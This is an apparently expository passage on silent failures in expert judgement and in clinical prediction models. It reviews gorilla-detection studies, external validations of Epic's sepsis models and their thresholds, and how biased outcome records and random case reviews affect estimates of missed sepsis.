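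The results for the anaesthetists and the large gorilla meet the strict test of the first prediction, because the less trained people did better. Hults and colleagues suggest that the students may have spread their attention more widely because they were less sure which signs mattered. The anaesthetists were probably concentrating on the heart and breathing.

The fingerprint result comes closest to showing a blind spot created by training. The large gorilla looked like thickened ridges, which analysts learn to ignore because they vary with finger pressure. But the gorilla had no bearing on whether two prints matched, so missing it did not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Across the whole test, analysts were right 93% of the time, against 69% for novices. The evidence is also fragile, because each group had only 20 people and the groups did not differ significantly when Robson and Tangen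 counted only people who mentioned the gorilla during the comparison itself.

More years of practice don't clearly make such misses more common. In one survey that Hults and colleagues review, 547 anaesthetists and 152 residents assessed simulated patients, one of whom had a gorilla's head hidden in a chest X-ray. Among the anaesthetists, 5.4% of those with up to five years' experience noticed it, compared with 2.7% of those with 16 years or more. The second figure is only two people, so the difference could easily be chance.

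### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In an external validation, researchers check whether a model like this works in places where its developer didn't test it, by comparing its scores with what happened to patients there.

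Epic reported that its sepsis model distinguished patients who develop sepsis from those who don't with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on data from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three external studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. At that level, if you pair a patient who develops sepsis with one who doesn't, the model gives the higher risk score to the wrong patient about a third of the time. For another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, the AUROC fell only from 0.73 at Epic's test site to 0.70 elsewhere.

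*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests several reasons for the first sepsis model's poor results, including its use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model can appear to predict sepsis when it is partly detecting that a doctor has already acted, which doesn't help a patient whose illness nobody has recognised.

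Nothing in the score showed that it had become less reliable in new hospitals. A low score could mean that a patient was well or that the model had failed to detect the illness. Independent researchers, including Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, found the weakness by comparing scores with patient records.

The size of the drop depends partly on the hospital and partly on how researchers score the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first model's external results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Researchers can score each hospital stay once or score every prediction separately. At one hospital in the 2026 validation, the newer model's AUROC was 0.82 when scored by stay, but 0.75 when each prediction was scored on whether sepsis followed within four hours.

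### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which had a different design and could be tuned on a hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong and colleagues tested the tuned model on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

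| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere. It matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 at every site except Michigan, where it fell slightly short. It did worst at Michigan and Oregon, large specialist centres with more complicated patients. More of their patients developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict than sepsis in people arriving from home.

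The thresholds matter most for silent failures. Under these settings, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and staff would have seen no warning that the scores meant something different there. Even at Michigan's own threshold, the model gave no alert for about 540 of the 1,345 sepsis cases there before the illness met the study's definition. A lower threshold would catch more cases, but even at the existing one, only about one in eight flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis.

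Epic advises ignoring the model's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those early scores are unstable. This is a crude way for the model to abstain, and unlike the detectors added to image classifiers, it applies only when data is missing. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the study's definition during that hour, before a blood count was available, so the model gave no reliable prediction for those patients and the accuracy figures exclude them.

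Other diagnostic systems also give unreliable confidence estimates. In the rheumatology study, Ada, an app that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, put the right diagnosis first in 54% of assessments, compared with 32% for the doctors. On difficult cases, though, it gave higher probabilities to its wrong diagnoses than to its right ones, which would have misled users who relied on those probabilities.

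### Failures that nobody records

A silent failure is recorded only if someone later discovers it. Hults and colleagues describe a patient who carried a 15-centimetre piece of catheter for 12 years while doctors overlooked it on X-rays and CT scans. Reports like this show that such errors happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar fragments remain undiscovered or how many scans doctors read correctly.

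Researchers can calculate a miss rate when they know the correct answers in advance. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, radiologists read MRI scans of 60 patients who were all known to have a certain kind of lesion. Routine readings missed lesions in 21 patients, or 35%. This rate applies only to patients with those lesions, not to everyone who has a scan.

The sepsis studies have a subtler version of the same problem. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so if neither the model nor the doctors recognised a patient's sepsis, the model's low score counted as correct.

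Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors treat 80 of them. The model raises an alert for 48 of those 80, but for only 2 of the 20 untreated patients. If the records count only treated patients as sepsis cases, they show a detection rate of 60% and 32 missed cases, when the model actually detected 50% and missed 50. The 20 cases absent from the records are probably the most unusual ones, since the doctors missed all of them and the model missed 18.

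Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is, because a doctor who sees one may order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. But the older model had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so the historical records had the same problem.

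A hospital can estimate its silent failures by reviewing a random sample of the cases that nobody questioned. Suppose a model gives 10,000 patients low scores, and experts review a random 500 and find five with missed sepsis. The best estimate is 100 missed cases among the 10,000, with a plausible range of about 30 to 230. To measure blind spots, the reviewers would also have to record which patients were unlike those in the training data. Even a large number of complaints, lawsuits and published case reports can't replace this sampling.

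### Following one model through retraining

We can't tell from the two Epic versions whether more training makes silent failures worse. The second is a different kind of model, so its improvement could come from its design, its data or the local tuning. All four health systems tuned it before using it, so Wong and colleagues couldn't say how it would have performed untuned. Neither their study nor the pooled results cover repeated retraining of one model.

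Their method would suit the question, though. After the switch, the hospitals kept calculating the old model's scores in the background without showing them to staff. A hospital could do the same with every retrained version, so that each one scored the same patients. Experts could then review a random sample of the low scores. If newer versions missed more of the unusual cases by giving them low scores, retraining would be creating blind spots.

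This is especially worth checking in medicine because if a hospital retrains a model on its own records, the training data will label patients with unrecognised sepsis as not having it. The model could then become more certain that similar patients do not have sepsis. Whether this happens often enough to matter is unknown, and more training on the same uncorrected records would not reveal it.
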